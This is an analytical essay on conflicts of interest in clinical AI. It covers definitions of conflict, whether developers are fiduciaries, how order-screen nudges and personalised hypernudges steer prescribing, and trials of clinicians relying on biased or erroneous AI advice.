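A doctor who sells the drugs she prescribes has a financial conflict of interest, since she earns more by prescribing more or by choosing the most profitable product. Divided loyalty can arise without any payment. Rodwin gives the example of a doctor who enrols her own patient in a clinical trial. As a clinician she should pick the best treatment for him, but as a researcher she wants a valid result, and the trial may give him something less effective than standard care. Both may still believe that the trial is for his benefit. A doctor whose employer wants shorter hospital stays also has divided loyalties, even on a fixed salary.

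The National Academies classify some of these cases differently. They distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties clash and neither has priority. In their example, protecting someone else may require breaching the confidentiality of a patient with a contagious disease. They also describe the welfare of trial participants and the completion of the trial as two primary interests that can conflict, whereas Rodwin sees a conflict of interest.

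This disagreement affects how to classify AI systems that aim to serve a whole population or to learn from the patients they advise. Under Rodwin's definition, a doctor has a conflict of interest if she owes loyalty to the individual patient and also works toward either of these goals. Under the National Academies' account, she may have a conflict of obligation if she does owe something to other patients, as doctors may in an epidemic or a severe shortage. Deciding which duty comes first would then require an argument, because a rule against undue influence wouldn't settle it. Advertising income and the wish to keep people using an app are secondary interests under either account.

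People can want different things without having a conflict of interest. For example, a patient may want an antibiotic for a cold when the doctor won't prescribe one, or an insurer and a drug maker may negotiate over a price. Rodwin calls these conflicting interests, which become a conflict of interest only if they compromise someone's obligation.

### Who has the conflict

When clinical software pursues a non-therapeutic objective, the interest behind it belongs to the people who chose that objective. The software has no interests and can't be bribed, but it applies their choice to each patient. A drug company's brochure has no interests either, yet a sensible doctor reads it with care because the company does. Identifying a conflict of interest therefore requires finding out which of the people involved also have a duty to the patient.

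The developer clearly has a stake. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) describes how private money increasingly funds research on medical AI, and cites a complaint that private sponsors treat research as an investment and rarely ask for a systematic assessment of whether anyone needs it. Whether the developer owes the patient loyalty is much less clear. Engineers don't swear the Declaration of Geneva, and no medical board can take away their licence. A developer may have duties under product safety law and its contracts, but these differ from a doctor's duty to put one patient first. If it owes no such duty, then on Rodwin's definition it has an ordinary commercial interest and no conflict, which is odd given that it has the most to gain.

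A hospital usually has both the duty and the stake. Rodwin says an institutional conflict of interest occurs when an organisation performs conflicting roles, typically because its financial interests conflict with its mission. His example is an institution that evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale. A hospital is in a very similar position when it tells its AI assistant which drugs to prefer and receives a discount on those drugs.

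The doctor has the duty but may have no stake in the targets the software serves. If her bonus depends on them, she has a familiar financial conflict. If she is on a fixed salary and doesn't care which drug the hospital buys, whether she has a conflict may depend on which of the two definitions is used. Rodwin's requires that she herself have the incentive or the rival loyalty. The law typically counts the financial interests of her family, friends and business associates as hers, presuming that she benefits indirectly, but it would be a stretch to include a software company whose staff she has never met. The National Academies' definition doesn't specify whose secondary interest counts, so it could cover her, but their examples are all things that the professional wants for herself or for people close to her.

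The patient has no conflict of interest in her own care, because she has no duty to make judgements on anyone else's behalf. But she bears the consequences of other people's conflicts.

### The argument that the doctor need not gain

There is a way to argue that something has gone wrong in the salaried doctor's case, whatever we call it:

1. Patients are entitled to medical judgement directed at their own interests.
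2. The doctor relies on advice that another party's gain has partly shaped.
3. The doctor can neither see that influence nor correct for it.
4. So the influence compromises the doctor's judgement, even if the doctor gains nothing.

The patient's entitlement to the doctor's loyalty is the least controversial part, as long as we don't overstate it. A loyal doctor can still consider budgets and other patients. If she tells her patient that the hospital can't afford the newer drug, she has considered cost without deceiving him. An influence that neither of them knows about is different, because nobody has decided that it deserves any weight.

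How much a doctor relies on the system varies from case to case. If she chose the drug before she looked at the screen, the system's slant did not affect her choice. But people buy these systems to rely on them, and doctors who send AI-drafted messages unedited are clearly doing so.

Most of the dispute is about whether the doctor can correct for the influence, since she remains free to disagree. That freedom helps when the advice is plainly bad. In a close call, she needs a reason to disagree in that particular case, and a defensible recommendation doesn't give her one.

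Some arithmetic shows what she would need to know. Take the invented patients from the two-term model, of whom half would do better on option A and half on option B, with a small outside interest leading the system to recommend B to 75% of them. Every recommendation of A is then correct, and one in three recommendations of B is wrong. A doctor who knew this could accept A without worry and spend her time on the cases marked B. A doctor who knows only that the system "may be biased" wouldn't know where to look. If she guessed the direction correctly and never chose B again, she would do more harm than if she had followed the system blindly:

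$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.025}_{\text{follow the system}} \approx 0.006 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.05}_{\text{never choose B}} = 0.025$$

These are average losses per patient, on the model's scale of benefit. Refusing B altogether makes the loss four times as large, because half of the patients need B. Even the well-informed doctor has to identify which third of the B recommendations are wrong, and the difference in those cases may be too small for her to detect. So the premise that she can't correct the influence is roughly right for close calls but false for obvious errors.

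The conclusion follows if "compromises" refers to the doctor's independent judgement, but not if it refers to her loyalty. Rodwin says conflicts of interest are a problem because they weaken both. The salaried doctor is still loyal and could truthfully say that she is working for her patient, but her judgement now depends partly on somebody else's revenue. It seems more accurate to say that she passes on a conflict of interest that the hospital or the developer holds.

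Conflict-of-interest forms ask doctors about their own payments and shareholdings. A doctor could therefore fill one in honestly and leave every line blank, even if another party's discount or sponsorship had affected her prescribing all year.

The doctor is no longer blameless if she has reason to distrust the AI's suggestions, such as learning that its vendor takes money from a drug maker, and keeps accepting them unchecked. She still has no financial stake, so her failure would be one of care.

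### Doctors have conflicts too

Outside interests already influenced doctors' judgement before the software arrived. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes financial conflicts of interest as prevalent among academic researchers and the leaders of medical schools. Rodwin cites a 2015 article in which Lisa Rosenbaum put the share of American physicians with some relationship to industry at 94% and argued that these ties rarely affect patients' health. A patient can ask why her doctor chose a drug, but she can't check the answer, and if influence works without people noticing it, the doctor can't fully check it either.

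Software is easier to examine in one respect, because its owner can repeat the counterfactual test a thousand times, which nobody can do with a doctor. If the owner let outsiders run that test, patients might know more about whose interests influence the program's advice than about whose interests influence their doctor's.

Two protections against doctors' conflicts of interest may be weaker against an AI assistant's. Doctors' conflicts differ, so a second opinion can help, since another doctor may have no link to the same manufacturer. But if both doctors consult the same assistant, the second opinion may repeat the slant in the first, and the patient will take the agreement as confirmation. Doctors also work under enforced rules. US federal law, for instance, regulates physicians' financial conflicts, including those that arise through family members. It is much less clear which of these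 rules would apply to a software company that influenced the same clinical decision.

The comparison therefore weakens any claim that AI introduced conflicts of interest to medicine, but it doesn't excuse them. A doctor with a consulting contract who uses a sponsored assistant may face a conflict from each, and the two won't necessarily cancel out.

### When the patient asks the system herself

Suppose a woman types her blood pressure into a chatbot and acts on the reply without involving a doctor. She relies on the advice and is usually less able than a doctor to notice that it is slanted. But a patient's entitlement to judgement directed at her interests comes from the doctor's promise, and here no doctor has made one. If the company behind the chatbot owes her only what it owes any customer, slanted advice may be bad for her without being a conflict of interest.

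In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange tries to supply the missing duty by arguing that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries of the people who use them. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interest and owes that person loyalty.

The developer has discretion over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can revise all of this at any time. Those choices affect the user's mental health, her time and her ability to make decisions. She is also vulnerable, because she can't inspect the training data or verify that the system works in her interest. Changing her settings or leaving doesn't protect her from choices the developer made for unrelated reasons. She also comes to rely on the system over weeks and months, as she tells it more about herself and it adapts to her.

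Lange accepts that discretion over matters central to someone's welfare doesn't by itself make a relationship fiduciary. Employers have such discretion over their employees, and the law doesn't treat them as fiduciaries. The relationship becomes fiduciary when one party undertakes, expressly or by implication, to act for the other, who reasonably relies on that undertaking. Lange argues that a developer gives this undertaking by designing an assistant that expresses attentiveness and concern for the user's interests, and so invites her trust. He adds that courts typically hold people to such undertakings even when the contract disclaims them, so a disclaimer in the terms of service would be a weak defence.

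The strength of the undertaking depends on what the developer built the system for, how much disclosure and personalisation the system invites, and how long the developer expects people to use it. Answering one question about one blood pressure reading would probably not be enough. An assistant that a woman has used for months, and that knows her medical history, would probably meet the standard, since Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant ordinarily meets all three conditions when used this way.

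Once the threshold is passed, the developer owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests ahead of the user's, and it can breach that duty without harming the user. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. The venture succeeds and the beneficiary is richer, but the trustee has still breached her duty, because the wrong lies in the basis of her decision. Similarly, in the blood pressure case, if a sponsor's payment moved a pill to the top of the answer, the developer has breached its duty of loyalty even if the pill suits the user perfectly.

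Lange sometimes overstates this, as when he writes that a conflict of interest is itself a breach of loyalty. Rodwin holds that a conflict of interest is not necessarily a breach or misconduct, and that the rules against entering one exist to prevent breaches. The trustee example supports Rodwin's view at least as well, because the trustee not only held a stake in the venture but also put the trust's money into it. Lange's conclusion is also milder than his claim about loyalty, since he allows commercial interests as long as they don't override the user's.

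He is more precise about metrics. Optimising for signals that track the user's benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence, under the duty of care. It becomes a matter of loyalty if the developer knows that the proxy fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Optimising for metrics tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start. The same distinctions apply to mistakes like the one in the care management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. The original label may have been an honest error, but keeping it for the money after the researchers had published their findings would have been disloyal.

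According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict, neutralise it or, failing both, stop the activity. He thinks conflicts are harder to fix in AI assistants than in medical practice. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, and one can imagine removing it. In a commercial assistant, the engagement metric may be closely tied to the training target, and engineers can't yet cleanly separate the two.

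The undertaking is the step that is easiest to dispute, because a friendly manner is not obviously a promise of loyalty. A shop assistant can be attentive without becoming a customer's trustee. The step is more convincing for a product that its maker presents as a help with the user's own health, and that asks for her lab results, than for a general chatbot that gets a medical question. Lange limits the account to voluntary use and leaves institutional settings open, so it doesn't settle what a vendor owes a patient whose doctor consulted the system without her knowledge. Under the account, duties follow control. If that extends to hospitals, a hospital that writes the system prompt would be responsible for the prompt, and the company that trained the model for the training.

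### The case against digital fiduciaries

Lange's proposal resembles a broader, earlier one by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who proposed that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those doctors and lawyers have to their patients and clients. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known criticism of the idea. Its main example is Facebook, so each objection needs to be checked against a system that gives medical advice.

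Khan and Pozen begin their *Symposium*, a summary of the draft, by pointing out that the directors of a public company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for those shareholders. So long as advertisers are the only paying customers, the company has little incentive to put users first. A statute could establish which duty comes first, but advertisers would still be the ones paying. This argument applies directly to a medical assistant funded by advertising. It applies less to one that patients pay for, though a subscription business also has a reason to keep people subscribed.

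The objection about expertise applies poorly to medical chatbots. Khan and Pozen argue that doctors and lawyers give individual judgements, whereas Facebook provides access to a communications network and doesn't need large amounts of personal data to do so. A chatbot that interprets a blood pressure reading gives something like an individual judgement. It gives a better one if it knows about the patient's kidneys and ibuprofen use, so sharing personal data is part of the service, as it is with a doctor.

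Consent is a problem in both settings. In traditional fiduciary relationships, the beneficiary understands and approves the core terms, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests and traits. Patients may be no better informed. Nearly half of the respondents in the Pew poll couldn't say whether AI had ever played a part in their care, and patients who don't know that AI is involved can hardly approve the terms of its use.

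Khan and Pozen's last worry is that the fiduciary label encourages complacency about the structural power of platforms, and that lawmakers will settle for it and give up on stronger regulation. Lange offers his account as a complement to regulation. He limits it to design inside companies and does not claim that it gives individual users a legal remedy. He also concedes that a developer could set up the review teams and audit trails he recommends, announce that it has complied, and leave the conflict unchanged.

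Even doctors may not have all the legal duties that the word "fiduciary" implies. Rodwin notes that medical ethics applies the term to physicians largely as a metaphor, and that whether the law holds them to it is a separate question. Still, a patient whose doctor betrays her can complain to a licensing board that can end the doctor's career. Calling a software company her fiduciary would not give her a comparable place to complain.

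## How nudges carry an objective into a decision

Owners of clinical software decide what a doctor sees first, what is already filled in on the screen, and what happens if the doctor does nothing. They can rarely order a doctor to prescribe a particular drug, but they can use these choices to pursue a non-therapeutic objective without making a false statement or removing any option.

### What counts as a nudge

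The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge". They define it as any aspect of the "choice architecture", or the way a choice is laid out, that "predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any options" or significantly changing their economic incentives (quoted in Capasso and Umbrello, 2021, *Designing AI Nudging for Social Good*).

On the order screen in the blood pressure case, a line stating that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure is information, because it gives the doctor a fact to weigh. A paragraph arguing that patients take combination pills more reliably is persuasion, which means offering reasons and openly seeking agreement. Coercion removes an option or punishes its use, for example by blocking every drug that isn't on the hospital's formulary. Deception creates a false belief, such as that no cheaper equivalent exists.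 A nudge, such as a box ticked in advance, can leave the facts and the available drugs unchanged, and it can work without the doctor believing anything new.

The borders are not always clear in practice. A warning can inform and nudge at once, depending on its wording. The burden of refusing also varies, since three extra clicks are little trouble at nine in the morning but harder on a doctor who is running forty minutes late. Doctors may also be free to refuse in name only. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) argues that if no clinician could check the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, the tool has replaced the clinician's decision, even if its vendor markets it as support.

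Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to steer people towards what is good for them, but their definition doesn't require it. A default that saves an insurer money is as much a nudge as one that prevents an overdose. Their usual defence of nudging, that people keep all their options, also fits medicine badly. In the standard example, an employer enrols a worker in a pension unless she opts out, so the person who can opt out is also the one who lives with the result. When an order screen nudges a doctor towards a drug, the doctor may still have every option, but the patient takes the drug and may never learn that there was a choice.

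Greenhalgh, Guo and Yeowell (2025), in *‘In the Midst of Every Crisis, Lies Great Opportunity’*, interviewed six people with experience of primary care in England's National Health Service about AI as a "clinical nudge". All six were positive, and one thought clinicians wouldn't lose their skills because "it's just pop-ups and nudges". But six people recruited through professional contacts can't represent a health service. They also seem to have been thinking of a prompt to consider a rare diagnosis, such as a spinal infection. It's hard to see what the software's owner would gain by slanting such a prompt.

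### One order screen

Suppose the doctor has decided to treat the woman whose blood pressure was 148 over 92, and types "aml" to find amlodipine, a cheap and common drug. Whoever owns the prescribing software can still influence which drug the patient gets.

The quantity field already contains a 90-day supply. That saves the patient trips to the pharmacy, but it also sells three months of pills before anyone has checked whether they make her dizzy. Defaults like this are probably the strongest nudge available. Mitesh Patel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that generic prescribing rose sharply once the order screen sent the generic unless the doctor ticked a box to opt out. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used several nudges together in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, a trial with Patel as senior author.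 They suspected that the default was the most effective nudge, but their design couldn't separate the effects.

The list under "aml" includes plain amlodipine and several pills that combine it with another drug. One of them has to be listed first, and a hurried doctor may choose it. It could be labelled "recommended" or "one of several first choices", and both labels might be accurate.

The timing of an alert also affects its influence. An alert that appears while the doctor is still choosing can change the choice, whereas the doctor has to undo finished work to act on one that appears after signing. Most alerts have little effect in any case. Zimmerman's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites a study in which clinicians ignored between 49% and 96% of safety notifications. An owner therefore has reason to use few alerts and place them well, and an owner with a financial stake would presumably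 take the most care over the profitable ones.

Because the screen lists only drugs, it also leaves out options such as stopping the ibuprofen or taking home readings for a week. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Zimmerman argues that prescribing software would steer doctors towards drugs even if no company paid for its alerts, as an opioid maker did with the records company Practice Fusion. People who get better without drugs leave fewer records for a system to learn from, and each new prescription can make the next recommendation more likely. Her essay offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. The bias is also hard to catch by reviewing the screen,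 because everything listed there is correct.

The counterfactual test has to compare whole screens, because an auditor who compares only the name of the recommended drug would miss most nudges. If the owner's stake changes, the software may still recommend amlodipine but change the quantity, the order of the list or the label.

### Recommendation or flag

The best-known experiment on wording comes from Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each described a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

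Some participants also saw output from a language model. The researchers had biased one version by training it further on just 2,000 short sentences, so that it suggested police help far more often for African-American or Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation to seek police help or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

Without AI, clinicians showed no measurable bias. With the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed reliably from 1. Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues guess that the biased model suggested the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The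 same model output had different effects depending on how it was worded, but each group had only 79 to 102 clinicians, and the effects of the recommendations only just reached statistical significance.

A newer experiment complicates the obvious lesson that software should describe the case and leave the recommendation to the doctor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The AI's advice on these cases was often poor. Depending on their group, the physicians saw one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid.

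Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The rate was 56.3% for physicians who saw a single recommendation and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the two kinds of advice was statistically significant. If the physicians who saw a single recommendation had always followed it, their rate would have been 31.8%. They often improved on a weak recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. The warnings were less prescriptive, but when the software advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

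So softer wording doesn't always protect the decision. A flag may be enough when there are two options and the clinician already has a sound view of them. In a complicated case, a definite proposal perhaps gives the doctor something specific to question. Still, the single recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase wasn't significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

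### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers have deliberately included wrong advice to see who follows it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI product was simulated, and real products may be wrong less often.

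Doctors may not notice that AI is influencing them. Saadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall but misled them into nearly half of the errors they made while using it. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Explanations, which designers had hoped would let doctors catch the software's mistakes, didn't significantly restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

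These experiments used programs that pick a category or a score, whereas a chatbot answers in fluent prose. Training in a chatbot's weaknesses doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of physicians using ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the result. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The group given suggestions containing serious errors scored significantly lower than the group given suggestions without errors.

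Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones changed to wrong. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the model kept theirs in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. If citations do sway physicians this way, a model's owner with a stake in the decision could influence it by choosing which genuine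 sources to display.

Nudges can also protect a doctor's judgement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint by a team that overlaps with Qazi's, reports a trial with 72 physicians in which three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light would be less useful against a slanted answer that was still medically defensible, because the answer would contain no error for the three models to detect.

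In nearly all of this research, the experimenters planted mistakes that a careful doctor could in principle catch. But a non-therapeutic objective has most of its effect in close calls, where there is no mistake to catch. Doctors are presumably worse at resisting a slant in those cases than at resisting errors, but these experiments didn't test that.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports some reassuring evidence from a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with real consultations. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. However, nobody was trying to slant PreA's output, and a comparison of notes can miss a small shift.

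### Why small shifts matter

Imagine that a new default changes only one decision in a thousand, a shift of 0.1 percentage points. Over a million encounters that is

$$0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000 \text{ decisions}.$$

If each doctor sees 4,000 patients a year, those million encounters come from 250 doctors. The default changes four decisions a year for each doctor, too few for any of them to notice.

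A statistician might not notice either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

encounters in each group, where $p$ is the share of patients who would get the drug anyway. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that comes to four million per group. A default could therefore change a thousand decisions in a health system that doesn't have enough patients to prove it. The experiments on wrong advice each involved a few hundred clinicians at most, so they could only have detected much larger effects.

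How bad this is depends on how much each changed decision harms the patient. In the two-term model, a small outside interest diverted some patients to the worse option, and they lost 0.025 on average, the equivalent of a 2.5% risk of death. A thousand such losses are as bad as 25 expected deaths. The 0.025 is invented, and many real changes, such as a switch between two makers of the same generic, would not harm the patient. Small shifts can also help patients. A default that moves one decision in a thousand towards better care is worth having, and costs almost nothing to run.

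### Nudges fitted to the person

In the examples so far, everyone sees the same screen. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that draw on large amounts of data and keep changing. Capasso and Umbrello explain that these nudges are networked and change in response to feedback from their users and environment.

On an order screen, it could work as follows. The software records which layouts, labels and reminders each doctor has seen and what each doctor then ordered. From this it estimates how doctor $d$ would respond to each available nudge $n$, and picks the one most likely to produce the order it favours, B:

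$$n^*(d) = \arg\max_{n}\; P(\text{doctor } d \text{ orders B} \mid n).$$

After the doctor acts, the software updates its estimate and tries again with the next patient.

Suppose that half of all doctors are susceptible to defaults and the other half to comparisons with their colleagues, and that the right nudge changes the order of one susceptible doctor in ten. Showing every doctor the default, or every doctor the comparison, changes 5% of orders. Showing each doctor the nudge they are susceptible to changes 10%, although the case for B is no better.

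Personalized nudges are also harder to audit. Doctors no longer all see the same screen, and an auditor who logs in will see the version for a new user with no history. Because the software selects whatever works, it may settle on a tactic that none of its designers would have defended, such as showing the prompt to one doctor only late in the afternoon.

The technique can serve any objective. If B is a kidney test that some doctors forget, fitting the reminder to the doctor is good for patients. Capasso and Umbrello worry that technology companies often design the nudges, and that these companies' values may differ from those of the people they nudge. They also noted in 2021 that researchers had done little to find out whether technological nudges make health care more effective. One of the better answers came from cancer clinics in Pennsylvania.

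### Conversations about dying

Most patients with cancer die without a documented conversation with their doctor about what they want from treatment. Oncologists find these conversations hard to start, and they correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months. To encourage these conversations, Manz and colleagues introduced nudges at nine oncology clinics in the University of Pennsylvania Health System. They started the nudges in one group of clinics at a time, in random order, so that each group served as its own comparison.

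On Thursdays, clinicians got an email with the number of such conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their peers, worded according to how well they were doing. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risk of death within 180 days, as predicted by an algorithm, provided the risk was at least 10%. They were listed as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. Clinicians also got a text reminder on the morning of the visit unless they had opted out for that patient. The ethics board waived informed consent because it judged the risk to be minimal.

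*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported the results for 20,506 patients after 40 weeks.

| Measure | Without the nudges | With the nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation documented, high-risk encounters | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation documented, other encounters | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or similar drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
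| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The changes in conversations and late drug treatment were statistically significant, but those in the last three rows were not. Earlier research had linked such conversations to better mood and quality of life, but this trial didn't measure either.

The nudges were also associated with lower spending. Patel, Heintz and colleagues (2024), in *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology*, studied 1,187 high-risk patients who had died. After adjustment, spending in the last six months of life was about $75 a day lower with the nudges (95% confidence interval $14 to $136), or $13,747 per patient. Most of the saving came from cancer drugs, and none of it came from hospital stays or hospice care.

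The saving alone does not compromise the nudges, because plenty of good care is cheaper. The counterfactual test is whether the health system would have sent the same messages about the same patients if doing so had raised its costs.

There is a fair case that it would. The trial targeted conversations, and the spending analysis came later. Ravi Parikh, a co-author of the trial, said in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the university, that not all the practices were paid for keeping costs down, and that there were probably still subtle incentives to give chemotherapy. Where those incentives applied, the nudges would have reduced the clinics' income. *End-of-life spending analysis of randomized trial of machine learning nudges* lists Parikh's advisory work for and research funding from the insurer Humana, which gains if patients get less chemotherapy, but also his stock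 in Merck, which sells cancer drugs.

Parikh said that spending fell in the nudged group whether or not a conversation had taken place. He suspects that the reminder still made decisions more centred on the patient. But a doctor who reads that a patient may soon die might also offer less treatment without asking what the patient wants. That could be better or worse medicine, but it isn't what justified the nudge. To find out which happened, researchers would need to ask patients and families whether the treatment matched their wishes. The nudges also may not have caused the whole saving, since the pandemic began during the study, as Parikh acknowledged.

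The trial counted notes written on a particular template, and the weekly emails ranked clinicians by that count, so a clinician could improve their rank with a short, clumsy conversation. This weakness is common in proxy measures and can arise even when no one profits from it.

Such nudges don't always save money. *A cost-consequence analysis of a nudge intervention to improve hospital care* examined a similar programme that told clinical teams in three large Australian hospitals about patients at risk of imminent death or deterioration. The programme cost 72 Australian dollars per at-risk admission, plus set-up costs, and didn't reduce length of stay or the cost of intensive care. A practical version of the counterfactual test is to look at which programmes a hospital keeps. A hospital that values these programmes for its patients will keep one that helps them even if it saves no money.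 If it drops that programme and keeps another that saves money but is no better for patients, its objective was to save money.

The nudges look therapeutic as the Pennsylvania clinics ran them, with savings as a side effect. The same software would deserve more suspicion if its owner kept the money not spent on patients' care. Such an owner could lower the 10% threshold until doctors were bringing up dying with people who had years to live. In the trial, 35.2% of the patients above the threshold died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3.4% of those below it, so the threshold greatly affects who gets the conversation.

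*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial of 4,450 patients, tested nudging patients as well as clinicians. Nudging both improved the rate of documented conversations only marginally over an active comparison group. A patient who is nudged does at least know that someone is encouraging the conversation.

### Some layout is unavoidable

People who defend nudges often say that no screen design is neutral. A list must have a first item, and leaving a quantity field empty is also a design choice. Removing the recommendations wouldn't make the system neutral either. *Owning Decisions* argues that even systems that only describe a case, without proposing an action, don't provide value-free information. On this view, if influence is unavoidable, there is nothing wrong with using it to save the hospital money.

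A list of drugs has to be sorted somehow, but that gives no reason to sort it by the size of the hospital's discount. The owner of the order screen could instead sort it alphabetically or by how well the drugs suit patients like this one. Many nudges are also avoidable, since nobody has to send the text message or write "recommended" beside the combination pill.

The defence is stronger when the options are equally good. If two manufacturers make the same generic at the same quality, the software has to list one of them first, and sorting by price harms nobody. But drugs that are equally good on average often aren't equally good for a particular patient. Two classes of blood pressure drug may perform equally well across a large trial, while one of them interacts badly with the ibuprofen a patient takes for her knee. A default based on price is harmless to her only if someone has first checked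 that the drugs are equally good in her case, and defaults usually make people check less.

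## Systems optimised for a population rather than the patient

Developers usually report a clinical system's performance as an average over many patients, and hospitals tend to buy the system with the higher average. A higher average can mean that every patient benefits, but it can also hide a group that the system serves badly and a doctor could have identified. In some systems, the average is high because certain patients get less so that others can get more. People call all three cases "population-wide performance", but only the third has a non-therapeutic objective by design, because it trades one patient's benefit for another's.

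### One rule for a thousand patients

Imagine 1,000 patients with the same diagnosis, who can take drug A or drug B.

| Group | Patients | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Minority | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A system that has to recommend one drug to everybody should pick A, because its average benefit is higher:

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.40=0.76 \qquad \text{B: } 0.9\times0.70+0.1\times0.60=0.69$$

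If nobody can tell the groups apart, A is also the better choice for each patient. A woman at the clinic has a 90% chance of belonging to the majority, so her expected benefit is 0.76 from A and 0.69 from B. The hundred people in the minority will do worse on A than they would have on B, but a doctor who cared only about this woman would still prescribe A. The advice would be the same if the other 999 patients didn't exist, so the objective is therapeutic. Much of ordinary medicine works this way, since doctors often have little evidence except averages from trials.

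Now suppose the doctor learns something that makes it more likely that the woman is in the minority, such as a blood test result. Let $q$ be the probability that she is. Drug B is better for her when

$$0.70(1-q)+0.60q \;>\; 0.80(1-q)+0.40q, \quad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The clue has to raise the probability from one in ten to more than one in three, but it doesn't have to be conclusive. If it raises the probability less than that, the average rule is still right for her.

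### When the doctor can pick out the minority

A doctor who could identify all hundred minority patients and give them B would raise the average to 0.78 without making anyone worse off. A system that recommends A to everyone therefore leaves each of them 0.20 worse off. Under the counterfactual test, this is an error because no other party gains from it.

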